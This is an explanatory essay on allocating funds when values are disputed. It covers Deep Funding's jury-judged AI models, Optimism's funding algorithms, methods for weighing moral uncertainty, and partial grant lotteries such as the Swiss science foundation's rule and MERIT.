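Suppose a juror says that one project is worth four times another. A model that gives them 8% and 2% matches that ratio exactly, while one that gives them 6% and 3% implies a ratio of only two. One way to measure the error is to square the difference between the logarithms of the two ratios, which here gives (ln 4 − ln 2)² ≈ 0.48. The model with the lowest total error over all the jury's comparisons wins.

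Buterin describes the approach as "AI as the engine, humans as the steering wheel". Experts cannot assess 40,000 links, but they can judge a few hundred, and models can extend those judgments to the rest. If a single AI did this, its operator would control how the scheme measures a project's worth. According to Gitcoin, an open competition prevents any one organisation from having that control, encourages people to find better methods, and lets the jury reject models that repeatedly depart from its judgment. Competitors don't know which links the jury will check, so they have to assess them all carefully.

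### What 45 jurors could settle

The 45 members of the first jury made about 650 comparisons over roughly nine months. The developer who later rebuilt the jury's software analysed these comparisons in *Lessons from Building Verdict*. Jurors disagreed 40% of the time about which of two projects was more valuable. Their median answer was that the better project was worth 5 times the other, but the weights that best fitted all their answers implied a median ratio of 1.8.

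The developer concludes that jurors exaggerated differences by a factor of about three, but some of the gap must come from disagreement among jurors. If 60% of jurors say that A is worth 5 times B and 40% say that B is worth 5 times A, their answers largely cancel. Averaging the logarithms gives a ratio of 5^(0.6 − 0.4), or about 1.4, even if every juror reported their own view accurately.

One juror rated Solidity, a programming language, at 999 times the value of Remix, a tool for writing programs in it. After the fitting, Solidity received about a quarter of all the funds. Nobody knows whether the juror intended this, because the software did not show how an answer would affect the payments. Extreme answers have the most influence when a method squares errors. An upper limit on ratios would have limited the damage, as would a formula that gives less weight to outliers. The second round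 used such a formula to calculate dependency weights from an AI's comparisons.

So little data also makes it hard to tell good models apart. If any two jurors disagree 40% of the time, and every juror is equally likely to side with the majority on every pair, then each does so about 72% of the time, since 0.72² + 0.28² ≈ 0.60. A model that always predicted the majority view would therefore match individual jurors only about 72% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

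Suppose two models rank the projects differently in 130 of the 650 comparisons, and the jury sides with the first in 72 and the second in 58. The first model wins, but a gap at least this large would appear by chance about a quarter of the time if the models were equally good. *The Legitimacy Engine*, an essay by a critic who took part in the scheme, points out that 64.5% of the comparisons came from a single juror with nobody to cross-check them. It calls the choice of a winner "statistically meaningless". That is fair for a contest this close but not for all contests, since a lead of 95 to 35 would be convincing.

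### Recruiting jurors and showing them advice

In the second round, the organisers tried to improve the data with new software called Verdict, which opened to the public in December 2025. Buterin shared the announcement, which brought many visitors, but after about three months some 50 people had logged in and roughly 20 had finished. Most of the data came from jurors whom the organisers had approached personally. For the hardest task, dividing a project's credit among its dependencies, nearly all the data came from sessions in which an organiser sat with or called the project's maintainers.

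The developer blames a lack of motivation more than the software, and proposes that each of the round's 98 main projects should receive money only after someone connected with it has completed the jury's questions. This would bring in people who know the software well, but it would also fill the jury with people whose projects are competing for the money. Barring jurors from comparisons that involve their own project would remove the most obvious conflict of interest, but they could still mark down its rivals.

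Verdict also showed jurors an AI-written summary of each project and an AI's suggested answer, with a ratio and a short explanation. Jurors praised the summaries because few of them knew all 98 projects. The developer wanted to give jurors a sense of what a reasonable ratio looks like and one informed view that they were free to reject. For dependencies, the software filled in suggested weights and asked maintainers to correct them. Maintainers typically changed four to seven entries instead of comparing dozens of items from scratch, and some added facts the AI did not have, such as plans for future work.

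The jury exists to judge models, but the summaries and suggestions both drew on weights from one existing model, and the developer instructed the AI to depart from those weights in fewer than 10% of comparisons. The studies of human reviewers found that people can defer to advice even when they are free to reject it. Suppose that model competes with an equally good one, so that independent jurors would side with each half the time when the two disagree. If jurors accept the suggested answer without thought in 20% of these cases, the model behind the suggestions wins 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60% of them.

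The problem is more serious for dependencies. In the second round, people could bet on the final weights in a prediction market, and the jurors' answers settled the bets. The AI's weights set the opening prices and were also shown to the maintainers. A maintainer who left them unchanged would confirm the opening price without adding any evidence. The organisers could measure this effect by hiding the suggestions from a random half of jurors and comparing the answers. They could also keep the neutral facts in the summaries and reveal the suggested answer only after jurors had given their own.

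### Pleasing the jury

Even independent jurors can mislead the models. A model earns its prize by predicting jurors' answers, which may not reflect what a project is worth. If jurors favour famous projects, a model that rewards fame will fit their answers better than one that measures usefulness, and it will extend the same bias to thousands of links that no juror has seen. Random checks detect only departures from the jury's answers, so they would miss this bias. Gitcoin acknowledges that a small or unrepresentative jury could bias the entire allocation. It also warns that projects could create needless dependencies to raise their own share.

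Choosing a winner also means that one algorithm determines all the payments until the next choice. In Season 7, supporters of the losing algorithms had no effect on the payments, although Superscale had two-thirds as many approvals as Goldilocks. Optimism could have split the budget among the algorithms in proportion to their approvals. In the simplified example with three applications, the rising one would then have received 45% instead of 31%, and the steady one 30% instead of 38%. A few votes could no longer redirect all the money, but some of it would be allocated by a formula that most voters had not approved.

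The designers expect competition to limit the influence of any single algorithm over time. Cervone (2025), in *Unpacking the evaluation algorithms behind Optimism's latest funding round*, describes the goal as a competitive market for ways of measuring impact, and Optimism's plan for Season 8 was to eventually let several organisations propose algorithms. That market had not developed when Retro Funding stopped. Deep Funding came closer to one, since anyone could enter a model. *Deep Funding*, a later proposal for the scheme, would also let people who thought a weight was wrong bet against it or pay for a jury to examine it. Its designers expect paid examinations to be rare, because the threat of one should discourage manipulation. Small projects might not be able to afford an examination.

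*The Legitimacy Engine* objects in principle to selecting algorithms by how closely they match a jury's answers. It argues that a funding formula always expresses a view of what matters, such as whether maintaining old software deserves as much money as inventing something new. A close match cannot justify that view if the organisers picked the jurors by nomination, invitation or application, and outsiders cannot see why they were picked. The essay proposes that a paid panel of 30 to 50 people, drawn by lot from the groups affected, first debate and publish the principles. Algorithms would then supply measurements and help apply those principles.

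Fit still matters on this view, because a panel's principles achieve little if the measurements are wrong. A public process also doesn't guarantee legitimacy. Optimism held an open vote with a healthy turnout and concluded that members who did not understand the options could not hold the scheme to account. A panel with time to question experts might do better, but someone would still have to turn its principles into weights. The GM dispute was about that step, and a change of 0.075 in one weight started an argument over who had the right to make it.

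## Allocating when there is no agreement on a good outcome

The dispute over Optimism's "GM" applications was partly about facts and partly about what the fund was for. Better data can bring people closer to agreement when they share an aim and have only a faulty proxy for it, as with the five-year limit in the UK liver score, but it may not when they disagree about the aim itself.

Suppose two councillors must let their one remaining flat either to a family in damp, overcrowded housing or to a single man who has been on the waiting list for eleven years. They agree on all the facts, including what will happen to whoever is turned away. One thinks flats should go to people in the worst housing, and the other thinks whoever has waited longest should come first. Following both households for decades would not show the city which councillor was right.

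Even when people agree on the aim, they sometimes cannot use later facts to judge an allocation. A funder that tries to prevent a rare catastrophe will seldom find out whether its grants made a difference, because the catastrophe probably would not have happened even without them.

### Why averaging rival scores does not settle it

An agency might score every option on each view of a good outcome and average the scores. To do this, it has to decide how points on one view compare with points on another, and the views themselves don't determine that. Suppose project A scores 10 and project B scores 0 on one view, while A scores 0 and B scores 8 on another. With equal weights, A wins by 5 points to 4. Because the size of a point is arbitrary, supporters of the second view could multiply all their scores by ten without changing what they believe, and B would then win by 40 points to 5.

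In 2018, Open Philanthropy, a large American funder now called Coefficient Giving, wrote that it was unsure whether helping a chicken counts 1% as much as helping a person or not at all. If a person is worth 1 and both views are equally likely, a chicken is worth 0.005 on average, so helping 300,000 chickens is better than helping 1,000 people. The calculation can also set a chicken's value at 1. A person is then worth 100 on one view and an astronomical number on the other. If that number is a million, a person is worth about 500,000 on average, and helping 1,000 people is better than helping 400 million chickens. Open Philanthropy found the first method more intuitive but knew of no clear principle for choosing between them.

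One response is to rescale each view's scores so that its worst option gets 0 and its best gets 1. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) illustrate a weakness of this method with an example in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*. A grant-maker is torn between a view on which all sentient animals count and one on which only people do. The last two columns give the equally weighted average of the rescaled scores before and after somebody submits a proposal for a cruel and nearly useless experiment on rats.

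| Application | Value if all animals count | Value if only people count | Average without the rat experiment | Average with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.93 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Eradicating a local disease | 15 | 9 | 0.70 | 0.91 |
| Experiment on rats | −50 | 0 | – | 0.00 |

Nobody would fund the rat experiment, but adding it to the applications moves the grant from disease eradication to cash, because it stretches the first view's scale so far that the differences between the other three applications almost disappear. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest setting the scale without any option that is worse than some alternative on one view and no better on any other. That solves this problem, but giving every view the same range is still a value judgement, because it treats a view on which the choice hardly matters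 like one on which lives depend on it.

### Rankings and Arrow's theorem

The agency could avoid scales by using only rankings. Suppose a nurse also applies for the councillors' flat, and a panel ranks the three applicants on each of three aims.

| Aim | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| House those in the worst conditions | Family | Man | Nurse |
| House those who have waited longest | Man | Nurse | Family |
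| Keep the neighbourhood mixed | Nurse | Family | Man |

Two of the three rankings put the family above the man, two put the man above the nurse, and two put the nurse above the family. Each applicant therefore loses a majority vote to one of the others. If the panel votes on one pair first and then compares the winner with the remaining applicant, the remaining applicant gets the flat, so the person who sets the order of voting can choose the tenant.

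The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule based on rankings avoids every problem of this kind. His theorem applies when there are at least three options and at least two people, or aims, with rankings to combine. It concerns rules that turn every possible set of rankings into one consistent overall ranking. No such rule can meet all of these conditions:

- If everybody ranks X above Y, the overall ranking does too.
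- The overall order of X and Y depends only on how each person ranks those two.
- There is no one person whose preferences always prevail.

Groups can sometimes decide sensibly despite the theorem. Majority voting gives a consistent ranking if, for example, everyone's preferences fit along a single line from left to right. Rules can also use the strength of preferences if everyone's scores share a common scale. Rival moral views often lack such a scale, and the economist Amartya Sen later showed that scores do not remove the difficulty without one.

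An agency therefore has to give up one of the conditions. A points count, with 2 points for first place and 1 for second, violates the condition about pairs, so a third option that nobody wants can change the order of the other two, as happened in the rat experiment. In the housing example, all three applicants get 3 points, so the count can't decide between them.

### Expected value across moral views

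MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, start from the standard approach to uncertain facts and extend it to uncertain values. A person multiplies how choiceworthy an option is on each moral view by their confidence in that view, and adds up the results:

expected choiceworthiness = p₁ × v₁ + p₂ × v₂ + … + pₙ × vₙ.

Expected choiceworthiness takes account of how much is at stake. In one of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's examples, somebody is 60% confident that eating meat is harmless and 40% confident that it is as bad as cannibalism. If they only slightly prefer the taste of meat, they should not eat it according to expected choiceworthiness, whereas they should eat it according to the likelier view.

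The formula works only if the views score options on a common scale. When their scales differ, MacAskill and his co-authors propose "variance voting", which rescales each view's scores to have the same variance before averaging them. For views that only rank options, they use a points count like the one above.

When competing views share a common scale, a view that seems very unlikely can still dominate the decision, a problem critics call fanaticism. Suppose a funder is 99% confident in a view on which A is worth 10 points and B nothing, and 1% confident in one on which B is worth 10,000 points and A nothing. The expected values are 9.9 for A and 100 for B, so a funder who maximizes expected value gives B the whole budget.

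These theories describe one person who is unsure what is right. A public body usually deals with many people who are each fairly sure but disagree with one another. It can use the same formulas, but the weights then stand for something like each view's share of public support. People who lose may not accept that a formula should settle the matter.

### Bargaining between views

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt ask what would happen if each moral view had a representative and the representatives bargained. They use a solution that the mathematician John Nash proposed for bargaining between people. For each view, they take the option's value v and subtract d, the value of what would happen without an agreement. With two views, the best option is the one that maximises

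(v₁ − d₁)^p₁ × (v₂ − d₂)^p₂,

where each exponent is the weight on that view.

This removes the problem of rescaling. Suppose a funder can divide its money between projects A and B, from the earlier example, and gives A a share s. The gains are 10s on the first view and 8(1 − s) on the second. With equal weights, the funder maximises the product of these gains, 80s(1 − s), which is highest when s is one half. Multiplying the second view's scores by ten changes 80 to 800 but leaves the best share unchanged. If the first view has weight p, the best share for A is also p.

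Bargaining also favours compromises. Suppose one project is worth 1 on the first view and 0 on the second, another is worth 0 on the first and 1 on the second, and a third is worth 0.7 on both. The third wins whenever the weight on the first view is between 30% and 70%.

However, the result depends on d, the outcome if there is no agreement, and nobody knows what "no agreement" between moral views would mean. It also depends on which decisions the bargain covers. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine Jenny, who has to decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to spend $1 million on local homeless people or on preventing human extinction. She is torn between a utilitarian view, on which the spending decision matters much more, and a common-sense view, on which the decision about killing does. If she applies the method to each decision separately, she tosses a coin for each,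 which is worth 0 on average on both views. If she applies it to both together, she kills nobody and spends the money on preventing extinction, which is worth 9 on both views, out of a possible 10. An agency that settles its disputes one at a time can miss such compromises.

In 2019 Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded that bargaining was worse than at least one version of expected choiceworthiness. In the published version, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024), they say it is an open question which is better.

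Greaves and Cotton-Barratt developed their method from the moral parliament, an idea by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and others. Each view has delegates, who bargain and vote. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call the idea "extremely underspecified", and the details matter. For example, if the parliament decides everything by simple majority and the delegates never trade votes, a view with 51% of the seats wins every vote and the others have no influence.

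### Giving each view its own share of the budget

A funder can also divide its money between the views and spend each share by that view's standard. In *Worldview Diversification* (2016), Karnofsky defended this approach for Open Philanthropy, which he co-founded. He uses "worldview" to mean a set of highly debatable beliefs, about facts as well as values, that favours a certain kind of giving.

Karnofsky's first argument relies on diminishing returns. He estimates that in some causes, ten times as much money achieves only about twice as much. Suppose there are ten worldviews, and a tenth of the money would achieve 5 units of good if spent on one worldview's best opportunities, but 1 unit if spent on any other's. Splitting the money equally achieves 9 + 5 = 14 units, while spending it all on the best opportunities achieves 2 × 5 = 10. But if those opportunities are more than nine times as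 good as the others, concentrating the money achieves more. Karnofsky accepts that the argument fails when one worldview's opportunities are better by orders of magnitude.

He also imagines people with different values agreeing, before they know who will be rich, that whoever ends up with most of the money will spend some of it on the others' causes until returns diminish. The rich person would lose up to half of what they could have achieved by their own standard, but everyone else would gain far more.

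Coefficient Giving still works this way. Its *Worldview Diversification* lists four worldviews: global health and wellbeing, catastrophic risks, scientific progress, and one that includes animals. The funder justifies this approach mainly by the lack of any shared scale for comparing them, and accepts that it will "fail to maximize impact by any single standard".

Dividing a budget into shares makes the allocation less sensitive to disputed numbers. In the first example, A is worth 10 points on one view and B is worth 8 on the other. Maximising expected value gives the whole budget to B if the weight on the first view is 44%, and to A if it is 45%. With proportional shares, that change moves 1% of the money. *Statistical foundations for worldview diversification* finds a similar contrast in a model with two causes, where maximising expected value means funding only one, while guarding against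 the worst case means splitting the money equally.

Shares also let funders take exceptional opportunities. In an example from Open Philanthropy, reforms to chicken farming achieve the equivalent of 5 years of improved human life per dollar, while the best ordinary charities for people achieve one year per $500. A new treatment for a rare disease then becomes available that achieves 2 years per dollar. This is 1,000 times as good as the usual grants for people but less than half as good as the chicken reforms, so the treatment would be rejected under a single ranking but funded from a share reserved for helping people.

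A city with 100 flats to let could allocate 50 by housing conditions, 30 by waiting time and 20 by social mix, each with its own score. Councillors would still argue over the numbers, but they could settle on 50 or 55 flats for housing conditions without agreeing how many years of waiting are as bad as a damp bedroom.

### What fixed shares waste

If supporters of two views each spend half of the budget on their favourite project, they may overlook a compromise. In the example with three projects, that split is worth 0.5 on each view, while spending the whole budget on the compromise is worth 0.7.

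Reserving shares of a budget for fixed causes can waste more money than letting supporters of each view control a share. If all of them think a new vaccine is by far the best use of money, they can all fund it. But if the rules reserve a share for animal welfare, that share can't go to the vaccine.

Fixed shares also prevent trades between years, as *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* (2023) points out. The table shows how much each cause would gain or lose, in its own units, from moving one million dollars.

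| Year | One million dollars in health | One million dollars in animal welfare |
|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 2 |
| Second | 5 | 3 |

If the funder moves a million from animal welfare to health in the first year and moves it back in the second, health gains 10 and then loses 5, while animal welfare loses 2 and then gains 3, so both end up better off. Supporters of the two causes can accept this deal without agreeing on the value of an animal, but they have to predict how good next year's opportunities will be and trust each other to return the money.

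Open Philanthropy considered deals in which, for example, causes that protect future generations might get more money if the risk of civilisation collapsing rose above an agreed level, and less if it fell below another. Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, explores a version in which each moral view starts with resources in proportion to a person's confidence in it and then bargains with the others. *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* calls such trading a hack and favours estimating the relative value of different causes. It concedes that nobody can yet do this well, and that estimates for work on the distant future are especially crude.

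### The case for a partial lottery

A city can divide 100 flats between several aims. When it has only one flat to allocate, it can instead divide the chance of getting that flat. If the city gives two aims equal weight and they favour different households, a coin toss gives each household a 50% chance.

In *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024) argue for lotteries even when an agency has a single score. They rely on the philosopher John Broome's theory of fairness, in which a claim is a reason why a good is owed to a particular person, such as need or merit. If two patients have equal claims to one kidney, giving it to one of them without a lottery ignores the other's claim. A fair lottery gives the loser what Broome calls "surrogate satisfaction", because they had a chance of getting the kidney.

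Broome extends this to unequal claims. If equal claims deserve equal chances, he finds it implausible that a slightly weaker claim deserves no chance. He therefore favours a weighted lottery, in which stronger claims have better chances. With claims of 0.51 and 0.49, the chances would be 51% and 49%.

The philosopher Brad Hooker objects that a weighted lottery can be very unfair when claims differ greatly. Jain and colleagues illustrate this with two patients, one with a 99% chance of surviving with a kidney and the other with a 1% chance. Few people would think it fair if the second patient won the draw. They propose a partial lottery, which gives some places to the strongest candidates, rejects the weakest and draws among those near the cut-off.

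Jain and colleagues also argue that a strict ranking implies more certainty than a score can provide. They tested partial lotteries on Swiss data about unemployed people. The test was for a programme that has places for a quarter of them and aims to help those who would otherwise stay out of work for at least a year. About 63% of the people with the highest scores stayed out of work that long, compared with 44% of everyone in the data. Jain and colleagues then gave half of the places to the highest scorers and filled the rest by lottery from the people around the cut-off. The share of selected people who stayed out of work for at least a year fell by only 0.8 percentage points. The drop was small partly because the score was not very accurate, so people just below the cut-off needed help almost as much as people just above it.

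An agency can also hold a lottery among the people its models disagree about. Jain and colleagues trained 11 versions of a model on different samples of the data. Anyone selected by all 11 got a place, and the others entered a lottery in which their chances rose with the number of versions that selected them. With one type of model, the lottery allocated 32% of the places and lowered the success rate by 0.2 points. A lottery of the same size among people near the cut-off lowered it by 0.6 points.

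In simulations with several decision-makers, lotteries also reduced the number of people whom every one of them rejected. As with separate scoring systems, that benefit disappears when each person can take only one job or flat.

### Doubts about chances as fairness

Hedden and Raghavan point out that Broome gives no real argument for weighted lotteries beyond finding the alternative implausible. Perhaps fairness requires giving the good to whoever has the strongest claim. They add that some people think only outcomes matter and that an unlucky loser therefore gains nothing from having had a chance.

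They also argue that giving more people a chance does not always bring a system closer to Broome's ideal. If the ideal chances for two candidates are 90% and 10%, giving the good to the first candidate for certain is closer to the ideal than tossing a coin. A lottery with badly chosen weights can therefore be less fair than no lottery, by Broome's standard.

These doubts are weaker against a lottery among candidates near the cut-off than against one among all candidates. When an agency can't tell who has the stronger claim, it can't be sure of giving the good to that person anyway, so it loses little by drawing lots.

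### How the Swiss science foundation draws lots

Research funders have made the most use of partial lotteries. New Zealand's Health Research Council began using them in 2013, and the Swiss National Science Foundation followed in 2019. Many funders set a minimum standard and draw lots among the proposals that meet it. In *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty*, Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2025) object that such a draw can reject an outstanding proposal and fund one that barely meets the standard.

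The Swiss foundation's method avoids this. A statistical model estimates each proposal's quality, with an interval around the estimate, after adjusting for strict and lenient reviewers. If there is money for k proposals, the funding line is the k-th highest estimate. The foundation funds proposals whose whole interval is above the line and rejects those whose whole interval is below it. Staff choose among the rest by drawing lots from a glass jar in public, giving each proposal an equal chance.

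Goldberg and colleagues prove that this draw cannot improve the expected result if the foundation fully trusts its model, because some fixed choice will do at least as well on average, whatever the foundation values. This agrees with the earlier argument for following a single score despite random error. A funder that wants a lottery on grounds of quality therefore needs another reason, such as not knowing how likely the different errors are.

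### A small MERIT example

Goldberg and colleagues designed a lottery for that situation, called MERIT. It assumes only that each proposal's quality lies somewhere in its interval, so any ranking that fits the intervals could be the true one. MERIT sets each proposal's chance of funding to maximize the expected number of true top k proposals funded under the worst of these rankings. It also never funds a proposal while rejecting one whose interval is entirely higher.

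Suppose a funder has four proposals.

| Proposal | Interval | Midpoint | Chance with one grant | Chance with two grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70–90 | 80 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 2 | 40–86 | 63 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 50–68 | 59 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 4 | 48–66 | 57 | 0 | 1/3 |

Suppose there is one grant to award. The best proposal must be 1 or 2, because 3 and 4 are certainly worse than 1. Choosing proposal 1 would miss the best proposal if that were 2. A coin toss between them gives the best proposal a 50% chance of being funded, whichever it is.

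When there are two grants to award, proposal 1 is certainly among the top two, since only proposal 2 could beat it. The other place could belong to 2, 3 or 4. Funding 1 and drawing one of the other three at random funds an average of 1⅓ of the true top two proposals. Funding 1 and 2 without a draw would fund only one of them in the worst case. If the Swiss rule uses the midpoints as its estimates, it gives each proposal in this example the same chance of funding as the draw does.

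Oddly, proposal 2's chance in the example falls from 1/2 to 1/3 when the funder can afford a second grant. Goldberg and colleagues found the same effect with the Swiss rule in real data from 2020, where raising the number of grants from 89 to 90 cut some proposals' chances from 75% to 52%. They prove that any rule that always gives the best worst-case result must sometimes lower a proposal's chance when grants are added. A modified version of MERIT prevents this, but in the example it would lower the secured number from 1.33 to 1.25, by giving proposal 2 a chance of 1/2 and proposals 3 and 4 a chance of 1/4 each.

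### Comparing the rules by their properties

Funders seldom learn which proposals were best, so Goldberg and colleagues compare the rules partly by properties that a fair method should have.

| Property | Fixed ranking | Swiss rule | MERIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never funds a clearly worse proposal over a clearly better one | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An extra grant never lowers anybody's chance | Yes | No | No |
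| A tiny change to one proposal cannot replace a fixed choice with a draw among all | Yes | No | Yes |
| Reversing the scale reverses the chances of two proposals | Yes | No | Yes |
| Always gives the best worst-case result | No | No | Yes |

The least obvious property concerns reversing the scale. Suppose a funder can support one of two proposals, with intervals of 0 to 1 and 0.1 to 0.2. The Swiss rule funds the first for certain, because its midpoint of 0.5 is above the whole second interval. If the scale is reversed, the intervals become 0 to 1 and 0.8 to 0.9. The funding line is now 0.85, which lies in both intervals, so the rule draws lots. MERIT draws lots in both cases.

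A fixed ranking has every property except the last, so the argument for MERIT depends on how much a funder cares about the worst case. In simulations based on the Swiss model, all three methods performed about equally well on average, provided the ranking corrected for strict reviewers. When Goldberg and colleagues measured the worst case, MERIT selected up to 19 percentage points more of the top proposals than the Swiss rule. MERIT was bound to do better on this measure because it is designed to maximise it.

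The size of the lottery depends heavily on how the funder sets the intervals. Of the 353 Swiss proposals, MERIT put 3.4% into the lottery when the intervals came from the foundation's model, and 26.9% when Goldberg and colleagues instead allowed every missing review to take any possible score. MERIT also ignores how far two intervals overlap, assumes that all grants cost the same, and is harder to explain to applicants than a single funding line.

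### Using intervals for disputed criteria

Goldberg and colleagues suggest that intervals could also represent disagreement about what counts. Suppose reviewers score proposals for scientific merit and for benefit to society, and a panel agrees only that merit should carry between 30% and 70% of the weight. A proposal that scores 9 for merit and 5 for benefit then has an interval from 6.2 to 7.8, and one that scores 6 and 8 has an interval from 6.6 to 7.4. Because the intervals overlap, the two proposals enter a draw if only one can be funded. The panel does not have to settle on one weight, and proposals that do well under every acceptable weight are still funded without a draw.

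A draw between proposals with overlapping intervals can fund one that is worse on both criteria, because an interval does not show which weight produced which score. For example, a proposal with 8 for merit and 4 for benefit has an interval from 5.2 to 6.8, which overlaps with the interval of the proposal that scored 9 and 5. The funder should check for such pairs before the draw. Goldberg and colleagues say that MERIT cannot easily use extra information about how particular pairs compare, and that solving the general version of the problem exactly is too slow. They suggest adding a rule that the better proposal in such a pair must have at least as high a chance of funding as the other.

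### What funders have learned from lotteries

Surveys that Goldberg and colleagues cite found that most scientists with doctorates support some randomness in awarding grants. Supporters expect lotteries to save reviewers' time, encourage risky ideas and stop money from always going to people who already have it.

The British Academy, which funds research in the humanities and social sciences, has tried a partial lottery for its small research grants. In April 2025 it extended the trial after both applicants and award holders had become more diverse. Since the applicants changed too, the draw itself may explain only part of the increased diversity among award holders. Perhaps more people applied because they expected a fairer chance under the lottery, but other changes over the same period could also have contributed. The increased diversity also doesn't show whether the research was better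 or worse.

A lottery among proposals near the cut-off can help a funder measure what its grants achieve for those proposals, because only chance separates the winners from the losers. The funder has to follow both groups and choose what to measure, such as citations, patents or public benefit. People who disagreed about the purpose of the grants may disagree about that choice as well.
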